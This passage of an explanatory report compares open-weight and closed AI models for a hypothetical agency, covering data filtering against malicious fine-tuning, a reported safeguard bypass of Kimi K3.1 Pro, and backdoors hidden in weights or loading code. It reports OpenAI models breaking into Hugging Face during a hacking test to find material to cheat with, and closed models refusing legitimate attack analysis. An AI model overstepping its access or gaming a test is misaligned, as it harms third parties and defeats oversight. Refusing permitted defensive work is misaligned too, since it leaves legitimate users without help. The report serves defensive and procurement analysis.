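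Ten thousand steps is a fairly small amount of training. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and its text amounted to less than 0.06% of the model's pretraining data. At that speed, the several hundred steps that defeated earlier defences would take around an hour, so filtering raised the time needed from around an hour to 17 hours or more. The attack stopped there, and nobody knows how much longer the models would have resisted. An attacker with the seven-figure budget that Wallace and colleagues imagined could train for much longer, but would also have to find and prepare a much larger amount of specialised text.

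Stephen Casper worked on the survey, on TamperBench and on *Deep Ignorance*, so the evidence against other defences and the evidence for filtering come partly from the same person. But in 2026 a separate team led from the company AE Studio also found that filtered models strongly resisted malicious fine-tuning.

A more basic limit of filtering is that a model can use information it never learned if someone supplies it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested models on them with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when they were given the abstract.

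This matters most for a model connected to a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues point out that somebody who can find the right paper could also read it without a model, so the extra help may be small. That argument is stronger for an expert than for a novice who finds the paper but can't follow it. The experiment doesn't settle how much a filtered model could help the novice. Its questions were meant to be trivial for anyone who had the abstract, and guiding someone through a difficult procedure is much harder than finding an answer in a paragraph.

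With circuit breaking added, the filtered models struggled to answer even with the abstract in the prompt. But when O'Brien and colleagues combined fine-tuning with the abstracts, all of their defences failed. They also trained models on false biology, hoping that wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than gaps in knowledge. This didn't work, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores.

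The models in this study were small and had not been trained as chatbots. Even the unfiltered one got only about half of the WMDP-Bio questions right. A much larger model might work out some of the missing facts from the ordinary biology that the filter leaves in, and this experiment could not have detected that.

Filtering also gives every user a model with the same gaps in its knowledge, whether the user is a vaccine laboratory or a terrorist. A developer has to decide to filter before pretraining, because adding the filter later means training the model again.

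### Confining dangerous knowledge to removable parts

Few developers could afford to train a leading model twice, once on all the data for trusted laboratories and once on filtered data for the public. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for getting both versions from a single training run, called Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM). AE Studio released the work in July 2026, in collaboration with Anthropic.

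Before training starts, GRAM adds a few extra units to each layer of the network, grouped into a separate module for each dangerous subject. When the model trains on a virology paper, it uses both its general weights and the virology module to predict the text. The training software then adjusts the module more often than the general weights, so most of what the model learns about virology ends up in the module, and deleting the module removes it. During training on ordinary text, the software occasionally switches on a random module so that the model's general skills don't depend on which modules are present.

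Roland and colleagues used four subjects in their main experiment: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Each subject's module can be kept or deleted independently, so one training run gives 16 possible configurations. Producing all of them by filtering would take 16 runs. Across the five configurations in the main comparison, deleting modules from a model with 800 million weights removed the subjects almost as completely as if the model had never been trained on them.

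They measured this with a compute ratio, which compares a model with an ordinary one trained on all the data. A ratio of 0.5 on virology means the model predicts virology text only as well as the ordinary model did halfway through its training. Performance on general text stayed close to the ordinary model's, so the loss of useful skills was small.

When Roland and colleagues fine-tuned the models on malicious data, GRAM resisted about as well as filtering did. They also tested MaxEnt, which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model, but most of the knowledge came back. MaxEnt had suppressed the knowledge without removing it, much as refusal training does.

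The results held for models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, and the larger models fell further behind their ordinary counterparts on the deleted subject. But the larger models still had more knowledge of that subject than the smaller ones, and absolute knowledge matters more to an attacker than this relative gap.

A simpler alternative did nearly as well as GRAM in the main tests. It filters the data first, then uses LoRA to teach each dangerous subject to a small, detachable set of extra weights. But when Roland and colleagues attached all four sets at once, performance fell in every category, which did not happen with GRAM. When half the data was missing its subject labels, GRAM also removed dangerous knowledge more thoroughly than filtering, because filtering lets unlabelled material through to the whole network. This could matter in practice, since no developer has accurate labels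 for the entire internet.

For an open-weight release, the developer would have to delete the modules before publishing, because otherwise anyone could use them. It could keep the complete model on its own servers for a vetted laboratory to use. Even without the modules, someone could supply the missing facts in the prompt, as with a filtered model.

GRAM is still far from that kind of use. Anthropic has not applied it to its production models, and Roland and colleagues have yet to work out how to train a GRAM model to follow instructions. They also mainly measure how well a model predicts specialised text, but a model that predicts cybersecurity text poorly may still be able to break into a computer.

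### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is a useful test of filtering at full scale because Moonshot measured the same model with and without filtering. It has nearly 3 trillion weights, several hundred times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*.

According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot noticed that the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws during training. The company traced the improvement to security-related text in the general training data and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. For the public release, it removed the security material from both and kept the general coding tasks.

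Moonshot then tested the resulting model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to run code of its choice on the target. Filtering lowered the score on this test from 90.5% to 81%. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the previous model, Kimi K3, had scored only 33.3%.

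Filtering doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth (9.5 points) of the 57.2 points that the new training would otherwise have added to the score. The comparison with K3 seems more relevant to somebody worried about misuse, since a hacker who can exploit four flaws out of five has little need for the others. The hacker could also switch to DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open-weight model, which scored 85.7% on the same test.

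The filter does not seem to have hurt ordinary programming ability much. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

Because the knowledge is still there, preventing misuse depends mostly on the released model's refusals. FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests AI systems for weaknesses, examined these refusals in November 2026. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. With a simple bypass, it complied with up to 99.4%, and the bypass worked in every field tested.

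Moonshot can't fix this in copies people have already downloaded. *Security Stress Test*, FAR.AI's earlier study of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, warns that once somebody shares a bypass for an open-weight model, people with little skill can use that bypass indefinitely.

### Why biology is easier to filter than hacking

Filtering left the small models in *Deep Ignorance* with almost no knowledge of biological threats, while K3.1 Pro remained very good at hacking. Much of the difference probably comes from how much each subject overlaps with everything else a model needs to learn.

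Dangerous biology has a fairly distinctive vocabulary, so a word list could clear more than 90% of documents without any further check, and removing the rest did little damage to other skills. But exploiting a software flaw mostly takes skills that any good programmer has, such as reading unfamiliar code, working out what a program keeps in memory and finding out why it crashes. A developer could delete every document about hacking and still teach the model most of what a hacker needs. To remove those skills too, it would have to delete material on ordinary programming, which is the main thing many customers want from the model.

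Biology also depends more than hacking does on specific facts. A novice trying to grow a virus needs details that a model can't easily deduce from general principles. A hacker can often give the model the program they want to attack, as Moonshot did in its test. O'Brien and colleagues found a weakness when they put the missing information in the prompt, and that situation is close to the normal one in hacking.

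Hacking skill is probably also easier to restore than biological knowledge. A computer can check within seconds whether an exploit works, so an attacker can train a model on practice targets without collecting any dangerous text. Wallace and colleagues did this with gpt-oss in 2025, though the model improved very little. Checking a biological procedure takes a laboratory and much more time.

In biology, vaccine and weapons research also share many methods, so a strict filter will remove some of both. Filtering out dangerous biology still looks worthwhile for a developer about to publish a model, because the measured downsides are small and no other safeguard inside the weights has lasted as long against fine-tuning.

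The comparison with hacking may still understate how well filtering works, because Moonshot started filtering late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of K3, so the model already had whatever K3 had learned about security in pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the start of pretraining. A developer would have to filter security material out of a large model's entire pretraining and run the same test to find out how much of K3.1 Pro's hacking skill comes from ordinary code and how much from the security material K3 saw before filtering began.

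## Choosing between an open and a closed model for sensitive work

The hypothetical agency that wants help with case files and internal code has to decide whose model to use and whose computers will run it. It could run an open-weight model on its own machines or pay a company to host one. It could also buy access to a closed model in a secured government cloud, meaning data centres the government has approved for sensitive information.

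The agency's network is isolated from the internet, which makes running an open-weight model in-house seem the obvious choice but doesn't rule out a closed one. US intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's closed model, Claude, since 2024, including for classified work.

### Three ways to run a model

| | Open model, agency's machines | Open model, third-party host | Closed model, government cloud |
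|---|---|---|---|
| Data exposure | Files stay with the agency | The host may be able to read them | The cloud operator handles them; the developer may see nothing |
| Control of versions | The agency decides | The host decides, unless a contract fixes the version | Depends on the contract |
| Inspection | Private tests and full access to the weights | The agency can study its own copy but can't easily confirm that the host runs the same one | Tests through prompts |
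| Dependence on a supplier | Low once the files arrive | Moderate, since other hosts can run the same model | High |
| Capability | Some months behind the best closed models | The same | Usually the best, but approval can delay new versions |
| Cost | Hardware and staff, however little the agency uses the model | Payment by use | Payment by use, often at a higher rate |
| Safeguards and updates | The agency supplies guardrails and installs updates | The host and the agency divide the work | The developer supplies new versions; the customer may still have to add guardrails |

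The best public evidence about the closed option comes from a lawsuit between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes Claude Gov, Anthropic's version for national security customers. According to evidence that the government did not rebut, Anthropic cannot see the military's prompts or alter or shut down a model after delivering it. Each new version is a separate model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving it.

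A closed model can therefore offer nearly as much privacy and control over versions as an open one, at least to a customer as large as the Pentagon. A small agency would have to check whether its contract includes the same terms.

The isolation that protects the prompts also removes some of the supplier's help. The commercial version of Claude comes with software that detects harmful activity and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a monitor that records risk scores, which Anthropic can't see, and the monitor can't intervene. The limits on how the military may use the model exist only in a contract. An agency may therefore not be able to rely on its supplier to catch misuse by the agency's own staff.

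Secured platforms can also make a strong model less useful. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official said they could do as much in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems. The official blamed GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, for offering no way to connect the models to other software or to build agents. This is one person's estimate. The department had also already announced in May that users had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents on the platform, so the official and the department probably mean very different things by "agent". The agency should still compare what its staff could do with each option's model and tools.

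Third-party hosting over the internet is not an option for the agency's case files, but it could be a cheap way to try several open models on harmless sample documents before the agency buys hardware.

### Savings, adaptation and competition

Forlini (2026), in *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*, reports that large companies increasingly choose open models for control over their data and costs, even though these models often perform worse. Many of the figures on savings come from companies with products to sell. Reflection, a New York company, says Beam is three to four times more efficient than other Western companies' open models. That comparison leaves out Chinese open models and every closed model the agency might rent.

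AISI, which has less of a stake in the answer, also found that an open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, was far cheaper per attempt than Anthropic's Opus 4.5 but less capable. The Daily Upside's *Reflection Wants to Deliver America's Most Powerful Open-Weight AI* describes a 6,800-task study by researchers at several American universities and Microsoft. On a third of the tasks, cheaper models cost more than expensive ones because they took longer and sometimes failed. The cheaper models presumably saved money on many of the other tasks, so the agency would need to measure the cost of a finished task on its own work.

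An agency that runs its own model also has to pay for hardware and staff. At the prices Solaiman and colleagues give, the eight chips needed to run a compressed Llama 3.1 405B cost about $200,000, or $50,000 a year if they last four years. If the agency also needs two engineers at $200,000 each, its annual bill is $450,000 before electricity, nearly 90% of it for staff. Running its own model would cost the agency more than a closed service at $100,000 a year, but could save it a great deal compared with one at $2 million.

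Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to The Stack, about seven times as many as the Llama model. At the same precision and prices, the chips alone would cost roughly $1.4 million.

**Adaptation to specialised work.** Anyone with the weights can adapt a model without asking its developer, as many people have done with IBM's Granite 3.1. Suppliers of closed models also adapt them, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov and OpenAI did with ChatGPT Mil, its version for the US military. But the supplier decides which customers are worth the effort, and it probably won't choose an agency with a few hundred staff and an unusual kind of case file.

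Outsiders tested Kimi K3 before and after Moonshot published the weights, which allows a fairly direct comparison of research access with and without them. CAISI and AISI had to work within the limits of Moonshot's hosting, while Irregular could later run the model on its own servers. Hossain and colleagues' tampering tests also required the weights.

Several companies can compete to host the same open model, so a customer who dislikes one host's price or terms can move to another without changing models. Developers can also learn from one another's releases. For example, Reflection published its post-training recipes along with Beam's weights (Deutscher, 2026, *Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes*).

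The agency may have fewer models to choose from than this suggests. In early October, the most used open models on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, came from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Z.ai. Forlini found Nvidia's Nemotron in sixth place, the highest for an American model, and OpenAI's gpt-oss in 19th. If government rules exclude Chinese models, as some already exclude DeepSeek's, the agency can't use most of the popular ones. Beam is a possible substitute, but in Reflection's own tests it performed about as well as GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had replaced by August.

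### When closed models refused Hugging Face

Hugging Face's investigation of the July 2026 break-in shows how a closed model can fail a legitimate user at a bad moment. The company had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. It says AI agents let it reconstruct the attack in hours instead of the days such work usually takes.

The staff had first tried Claude Opus and Claude Fable. In a technical account that PromptArmor quotes, Hugging Face wrote that these models "refused a large part of that work" because their guardrails treated studying an attack like carrying one out. The intruder, which was not hindered by such refusals, turned out to be a group of OpenAI models. They were taking a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face to look for secret information that would help them cheat.

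Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it has an interest in giving this account. But OpenAI, which mostly sells closed models, confirms that Hugging Face was already using open models to reconstruct the attack when the two companies' teams made contact.

Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, concluded that American companies should stop restricting tasks that Chinese models handle. Hugging Face, by contrast, wrote that the incident was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, and advised defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines before an attack.

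A closed supplier can also relax its guardrails for customers it trusts. OpenAI did this for Hugging Face after the incident, according to the security company Vectra AI. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ran into refusals from the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to resolve them. These arrangements take time, which a security team doesn't have during an attack. An agency whose files contain malicious code or descriptions of violent crime should test a closed model on realistic examples before signing a contract.

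Governments can also interrupt access to closed models. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to block distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after reports that someone had found a way around Fable's cyber guardrails. Anthropic re-released the models with stronger safeguards on 30 June, about two weeks before Hugging Face's staff tried to use Fable. Export controls could not have stopped GLM-5.2 from running on a server that already held a copy.

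### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, arguing that Claude was not safe for either. The Pentagon objected to letting a supplier decide which lawful operations it could carry out.

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply chain risk, which allows the Pentagon to exclude it from contracts for sensitive systems. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week.

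The Pentagon had six months to do the same and took longer. In September Emil Michael, its technology chief, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models, including everything on Maven, the military's main platform for organising intelligence. People familiar with the matter later told the BBC that the military had still been using Claude for intelligence gathering and operations against Iran the week before the department announced it had stopped. In the BBC's report, carried by MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, Georgetown University researcher Lauren Kahn says the delay shows that such models are "not just plug and play".

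Michael told Vincent that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because the leading model can change every month. That seems right, but each extra model needs its own testing, and staff have to learn how it behaves.

Two courts have since disagreed about Hegseth's decision. In August the California court ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a second designation, made under a different law, by two votes to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's critical analysis, explains that the appeals court thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) notes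 that the court also relied on Claude's refusals at one agency and did not require any sign of malice. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November.

An open-weight model would have solved only part of the Pentagon's problem. The Pentagon would not have had to negotiate with the developer over a continuing service, though an open model's licence can also forbid certain uses. But the government ordered its own agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, rather than Anthropic cutting the Pentagon off, and it could give the same order about an open model. Removing an open model from Maven would also take work. If training a model and supplying updates is enough to make a company a risk, the developer of an open-weight model could be one too.

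### What the Pentagon has deployed

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including Reflection, to put their AI on its classified networks. Michael told Breaking Defense (2026) that open source was "a new effort" at the department and that he wanted a diverse supply.

The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* commits the eight companies to providing resources for Impact Level 6 and Impact Level 7 networks. Level 6 networks hold information classified up to secret, and Level 7 networks are more restricted. The announcement describes plans and does not state that any of the companies' models was already running on these networks. Reflection could not have supplied a model immediately because, as TechSpot pointed out at the time, it had not yet released one. It unveiled Beam five months later.

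More is known about the closed models. Since 31 August, staff have been able to use ChatGPT and Grok alongside Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, reports that all three are approved for Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified information. Michael has also said that people working on Maven use ChatGPT and Grok.

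The public record shows that Reflection has an agreement to deploy its models on classified networks, but not yet that it has deployed them. In a July letter, *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that the Pentagon had released no meaningful information about contractual limits on these tools. Other agencies therefore can't cite the Pentagon as proof that an open-weight model works on classified material.

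### What someone can learn from the weights

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told an interviewer that open source "frankly enhanced" safety and security. Reflection makes a similar argument on its website, saying that more researchers can find and fix problems in systems open to inspection. Nvidia has invested in Reflection and sells the chips that many open models run on, but the claim still deserves an answer.

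Having the weights does let the agency learn things it couldn't learn from a closed service. It can run as many prompts as it likes without revealing its concerns to a supplier. It can test the model without guardrails, to see what the model does when nothing filters its answers, and record the network's internal activity as it responds. It can fine-tune a copy to stop refusing requests and see how it behaves, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. It can also compare two versions weight by weight and keep using the exact file it tested.

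None of this reveals what the developer trained the model on. Training sets the weights through billions of small adjustments, and nobody knows how to recover a full list of the training documents from the weights. The agency therefore can't establish whether a data supplier slipped in poisoned examples, or whether a model scored well on an exam because the questions were in its training data. It also can't prove the model has no backdoor, because no one can test every phrase that might trigger one.

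Having the training data would help people detect tampering, but only to a limited extent. O'Brien and colleagues could filter out dangerous biology with little compute because they knew what they were looking for. Someone looking for a backdoor may not know which phrase triggers it, and the poisoned documents could look harmless. Recipes like Reflection's describe how a developer trained a model, but without the data, they can't show whether somebody tampered with it.

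An open-weight model gives a single buyer a limited advantage over a closed one. The Pentagon tested Claude by giving it prompts that resembled real work and comparing its answers with those of other models and people. Most agencies would test an open-weight model in much the same way. According to the California court, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and an open-weight model is also a black box in this sense.

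Open weights help more when many skilled outsiders study the same model and publish what they find, but somebody still has to act on the findings. If the agency were running Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, it would have to learn about the bypass that FAR.AI found and add its own protection.

### When a closed model is safer

An organisation without security staff should usually choose a closed model in a cloud approved for its data. Running a model in-house puts sensitive files on a powerful server that somebody has to patch and watch. Hugging Face has far more expertise in securing servers than most government offices, and an intruder still got in through its data-processing software, stole credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. A government office running its own model would not accept files from the public as Hugging Face does, but it might take much longer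 to notice a break-in.

A closed service also makes sense if the agency needs a model only occasionally, or if its work is hard enough that using a model several months behind would cause serious mistakes. A commercial supplier's monitoring can also catch some misuse by employees, whereas an agency that runs an open model has to build those controls itself. GLM-5.2 wrote exploits when a request didn't sound malicious, which suggests that the agency shouldn't rely on the model's refusals.

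An open model is the better choice for an agency that needs the same version for many years, or for one that has capable staff and does work that closed models refuse to help with. It may also be the only choice if no supplier of closed models has approval for the agency's network.

The hypothetical agency could reasonably use both an open and a closed model. If it has engineers to maintain the server, it can use the open model to summarise the case files. These are its most sensitive material, and summarising them probably doesn't require the best model. Writing code benefits more from a stronger model, so a closed one in the government cloud may suit the internal tools, provided the code isn't secret. The contract should specify who can see the prompts, which uses the supplier forbids and how much notice it must give before withdrawing a version.

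If the agency relies mainly on a closed model, it should still keep an open one installed and tested on real tasks. Hugging Face could switch to GLM-5.2 during an emergency because running open models is its business. An ordinary agency would need to have installed and tested the model beforehand.

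## Verifying that the model file is the one its developer published

Suppose the hypothetical agency has picked an open-weight model for its case files. Before anyone loads it, staff should identify the model's publisher, get the developer's fingerprint for the files through a channel they trust, and verify the signature. They should then record the licence and parent models, scan the files, and store the approved copy where nobody can overwrite it. These checks establish the model's provenance, the verifiable record of where it came from and what people have done to it.

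In joint guidance from October 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to check where a model came from before testing how it behaves, because "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves", according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. Test results are worthless if the agency ends up running a different file from the one that was tested.

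*Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) announced the guidance on 16 October. The guidance sorts risks into five categories (cybersecurity, data protection, content, human-AI interaction, and bias) and 30 narrower types. Its main warning is that organisations running open-weight models may have to supply their own safety and security controls. On 1 December, NVIDIA released testing tools that use the same list of risks (Infosecurity Magazine, *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*, 2026).

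### Fingerprints and signatures

The agency should follow the link from the developer's website to its official Hugging Face account. Searching for the model and taking the most popular result is riskier, because that copy may come from a repackager such as lmstudio-community.

The fingerprint is a cryptographic hash, a short code that software calculates from every bit of a file. SHA-256, the usual method, produces 64 characters whether the file holds one page of text or 800 gigabytes of weights. If someone alters a single weight, the code changes completely, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the same code. The agency calculates the hash of its download and compares it with the one the developer published.

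The reliability of a hash comparison depends on where the expected hash came from. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) points out that a hash supplied with a malicious file proves nothing about the file. An intruder who can replace the model on a download page can probably also replace the hash beside it.

A digital signature removes most of this difficulty. The developer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. Software uses the private key and the file's hash to make the signature, and anyone can use the public key to confirm that the holder of the private key made it. An intruder can swap the file but can't produce a valid signature for the replacement without the private key. The agency still has to get the right public key from a trustworthy source, but the same key can work for all of a developer's models.

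Developers sometimes lose their private keys or have them stolen. Sigstore, an open-source signing system, avoids long-lived keys. The developer logs in with an existing account and receives a certificate that ties a temporary key to that account. Sigstore then records the signature in a transparency log, a public list that nobody can edit without being detected. The log doesn't prevent account theft, but if a thief signs a model with a stolen account, a developer who checks the log can find the signature. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) notes that the log records who signed a file but not which website distributed it.

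The agency also has to decide in advance whose signature it will accept, because a criminal can sign a tampered model with their own account and the signature will be valid. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows a model verification tool that takes the signer's expected identity as well as the signature, which guards against accepting a valid signature from the wrong signer.

### How many models are signed?

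A model usually consists of many files, so signing the weights alone would leave the others unprotected. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has developed a common format called OpenSSF Model Signing. It lists the hash of every file in the model, including the configuration and the tokenizer (which splits text into the units a model reads), and the developer signs the whole list. If anyone changes a listed file, verification fails. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer released the software for this in April 2025 (*Launch of Model Signing v1.0*).

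According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google's Kaggle platform has also adopted the same signing format.

There is little data on the rest. The latest count across Hugging Face appears to be from *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023), which found signed changes in 132 of 63,182 model repositories, or 0.21%. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) found that Hugging Face did not publish its users' public keys, which made signatures hard for outsiders to check. The researchers had to rely on the website's report of whether each signature was valid. Both studies predate OpenSSF's signing format, and the share of repositories with signed changes may have risen since.

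A signature also protects only the users who check it. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that checking signatures when a server downloads a model was still a manual step, which a busy administrator can easily skip.

Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to record the integrity of an unsigned model as an open risk. If signing is still as rare as it was in 2023, that warning will appear beside almost every model a company uses, and staff may stop noticing it. The agency can reduce the risk by downloading an unsigned model from the developer's official account, asking the developer to confirm the hash through a separate channel, and treating any later change as suspicious. Without that confirmation, the agency would be relying on what security engineers call trust on first use, which catches a swap made after the first download but not one made before it.

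### A signed copy of a copy

Suppose a developer publishes a signed base model. A legal software company fine-tunes it on court documents and signs the result. A volunteer then compresses the company's model, signs the compressed file and uploads it. The agency downloads this last file, checks the volunteer's signature and finds it valid.

The agency now knows that the file hasn't changed since the volunteer signed it. It doesn't know whether the volunteer started from the company's model, whether the volunteer altered anything along the way, or whether the company started from the developer's genuine base model.

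To connect the files, each party has to sign a statement that includes the hash of the file it started from. The agency can then follow the hashes back from the compressed copy to the base model.

| File | What the signed record should contain | How an outsider could test the record |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Training data, code and settings | Repeat the training, which is almost never affordable |
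| Fine-tuned model | Hash of the base model, fine-tuning data and settings | Repeat the fine-tuning, if the company shares its data; the result may not match exactly |
| Compressed copy | Hash of the fine-tuned model, compression software and settings | Repeat the compression and compare hashes |

Software engineers already have formats for such records, including the widely used SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) explains that an SLSA record lists who or what built a piece of software, the build instructions and settings, and the hashes of its components.

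SLSA also grades how far a buyer can trust the record. At build level 1, a record exists, but its author could have made it up. At level 2, a hosted build service generates and signs the record. Level 3 adds protections that make the record very hard to forge, even for the person who ordered the build. If the volunteer had compressed the model on a level 3 service, they would have found it very hard to lie about which file they started from, but that file could still have been unsafe.

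A bill of materials is a simpler document that lists a product's components. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now cover models and datasets as well as code. If researchers later discover a flaw in the base model, the agency can search its bills of materials for every system that contains it. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) cautions that such a list doesn't record how the components were changed or whether anyone reviewed the changes. Some entries may also be unverified claims by the supplier. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) describes a tool that labels each detail as declared, inferred or unresolved, so the agency could at least see which details nobody has confirmed.

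The agency should keep the licences of all parent models with these records, because the base model's terms may still apply to the compressed copy.

### Repeating the compression

A dishonest volunteer can sign a false statement, so unless a trusted service compressed the model, the only thorough check is to repeat the compression and see whether it produces the same file. This kind of check is possible for ordinary software, since independent builders can exactly reproduce more than 96% of the packages in Debian, a version of the Linux operating system.

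Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, investigated whether outsiders could do the same with compressed models. They examined the 200 most downloaded Hugging Face repositories offering GGUF files, the usual format for compressed models, and excluded two that contained no GGUF weights. None of the other 198 had published all the information the test required. The original weights and any calibration data, which helps the software decide how to compress the weights, were available for 148. But no repository recorded the full build environment, such as the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings, and GGUF has no field for this information.

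The environment matters because it affects how the computer rounds its calculations. When a processor multiplies two numbers and adds a third, it can round after each operation or only once at the end, depending on a compiler setting. The difference is tiny, but it can change the scale that the compression software chooses for a block of weights, and therefore the file.

Liu and Tsai tried to repeat the compression for four repositories that had disclosed their main inputs. Using only the published information, they couldn't reproduce any of the standard 4-bit files. After they supplied the missing rounding setting and, for some models, details of how the publisher had compressed each part of the network, they exactly matched seven of eight files on one common type of processor and five of eight on another. In a separate test, one compiler setting produced identical files on every platform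 they tried and increased the model's prediction error by only 0.06%. The most popular compression software doesn't use that setting by default.

A copy that nearly matches the developer's file may still have been tampered with. Liu and Tsai found that someone could alter up to about 0.2% of the weights and the changes would look like ordinary rounding differences. A more targeted change escaped their statistical tests entirely. Tanveer planted a hidden response in an uncompressed model, Microsoft's Phi-2, by changing about 0.0002% of its weights, a thousandth of the share that Liu and Tsai found could pass as rounding.

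These results strengthen the case for the agency to compress the original itself, if it has the hardware. It should still test both the original and the compressed version, because an attacker can prepare weights that behave well at full precision but misbehave once compressed, even if the agency does the compression correctly.

### Parents that the label doesn't mention

Records of parent models can also correct false assumptions about a model's origin. NVIDIA's Nemotron models are popular American open models, but Cisco's *Models Don't Have Passports* points out that public documentation lists Alibaba's Qwen as the base of some of them. An agency that chose Nemotron to avoid Chinese models could therefore be running a model derived from one.

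Cisco compared the two families' weights and behaviour and could still detect the relationship after NVIDIA's further training. Such comparisons help when the records are missing, but they require access to a suspected parent model, and similarity doesn't show that the later model inherited anything harmful. Cisco cites earlier research in which backdoors and biases survived further training and re-release, so the parent's history is worth checking even when a well-known company published the final model.

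### Files that can run code

Older models often come in Pickle, a Python file format that can run code when somebody opens the file. A malicious Pickle file could steal passwords from the agency's server before anyone uses the model. Safetensors, a newer format from Hugging Face, stores the weights without executable code. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* reports that Hugging Face has offered Safetensors to the PyTorch Foundation, which oversees one of the main programs for building models. The agency should choose Safetensors where it can, and convert any Pickle file on an isolated machine that holds nothing valuable.

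Hugging Face scans uploads for malware, dangerous Pickle files and accidentally published passwords. It also uses scanners from two outside companies, Protect AI and JFrog, according to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025). Scanning is useful, but a match does not always mean that a file is malicious. In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026), 2,562 Hugging Face repositories, 6.98% of those examined, triggered at least one malware-scanning rule. About 83% of the matches came from a rule that recognises a file format for 3D drawings, and few of the rest pointed to actual malware. Scanners can also miss threats, and researchers at the security company F5, quoted by Help Net Security, warn against treating a platform's scan as a guarantee.

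Even a model stored in Safetensors files needs code that arranges its weights into a working network. Standard software includes this code for common designs, but a model with a new design may come with its own. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2026) showed that small changes to this code can plant a backdoor without poisoned training data. In tests on several families of models that work with images and text, the altered models behaved normally until a chosen trigger appeared, then produced what the attacker wanted.

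Reading the code before running it may not catch such changes, because Briglia and colleagues cite earlier studies in which they were hard to find even in simpler models. Briglia and colleagues also studied people reviewing the altered code, but that study was small and qualitative, so the agency can't use it to estimate how often a trained reviewer would catch the problem. Choosing a model that standard software supports and refusing to run any code supplied with it is more dependable.

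### The chat template

A chat template is a small program that arranges each prompt for the model. It combines the administrator's standing instructions, the conversation so far and the user's latest question into a single text, with markers that identify each part. GGUF files contain the template along with the weights, and most users never look at it.

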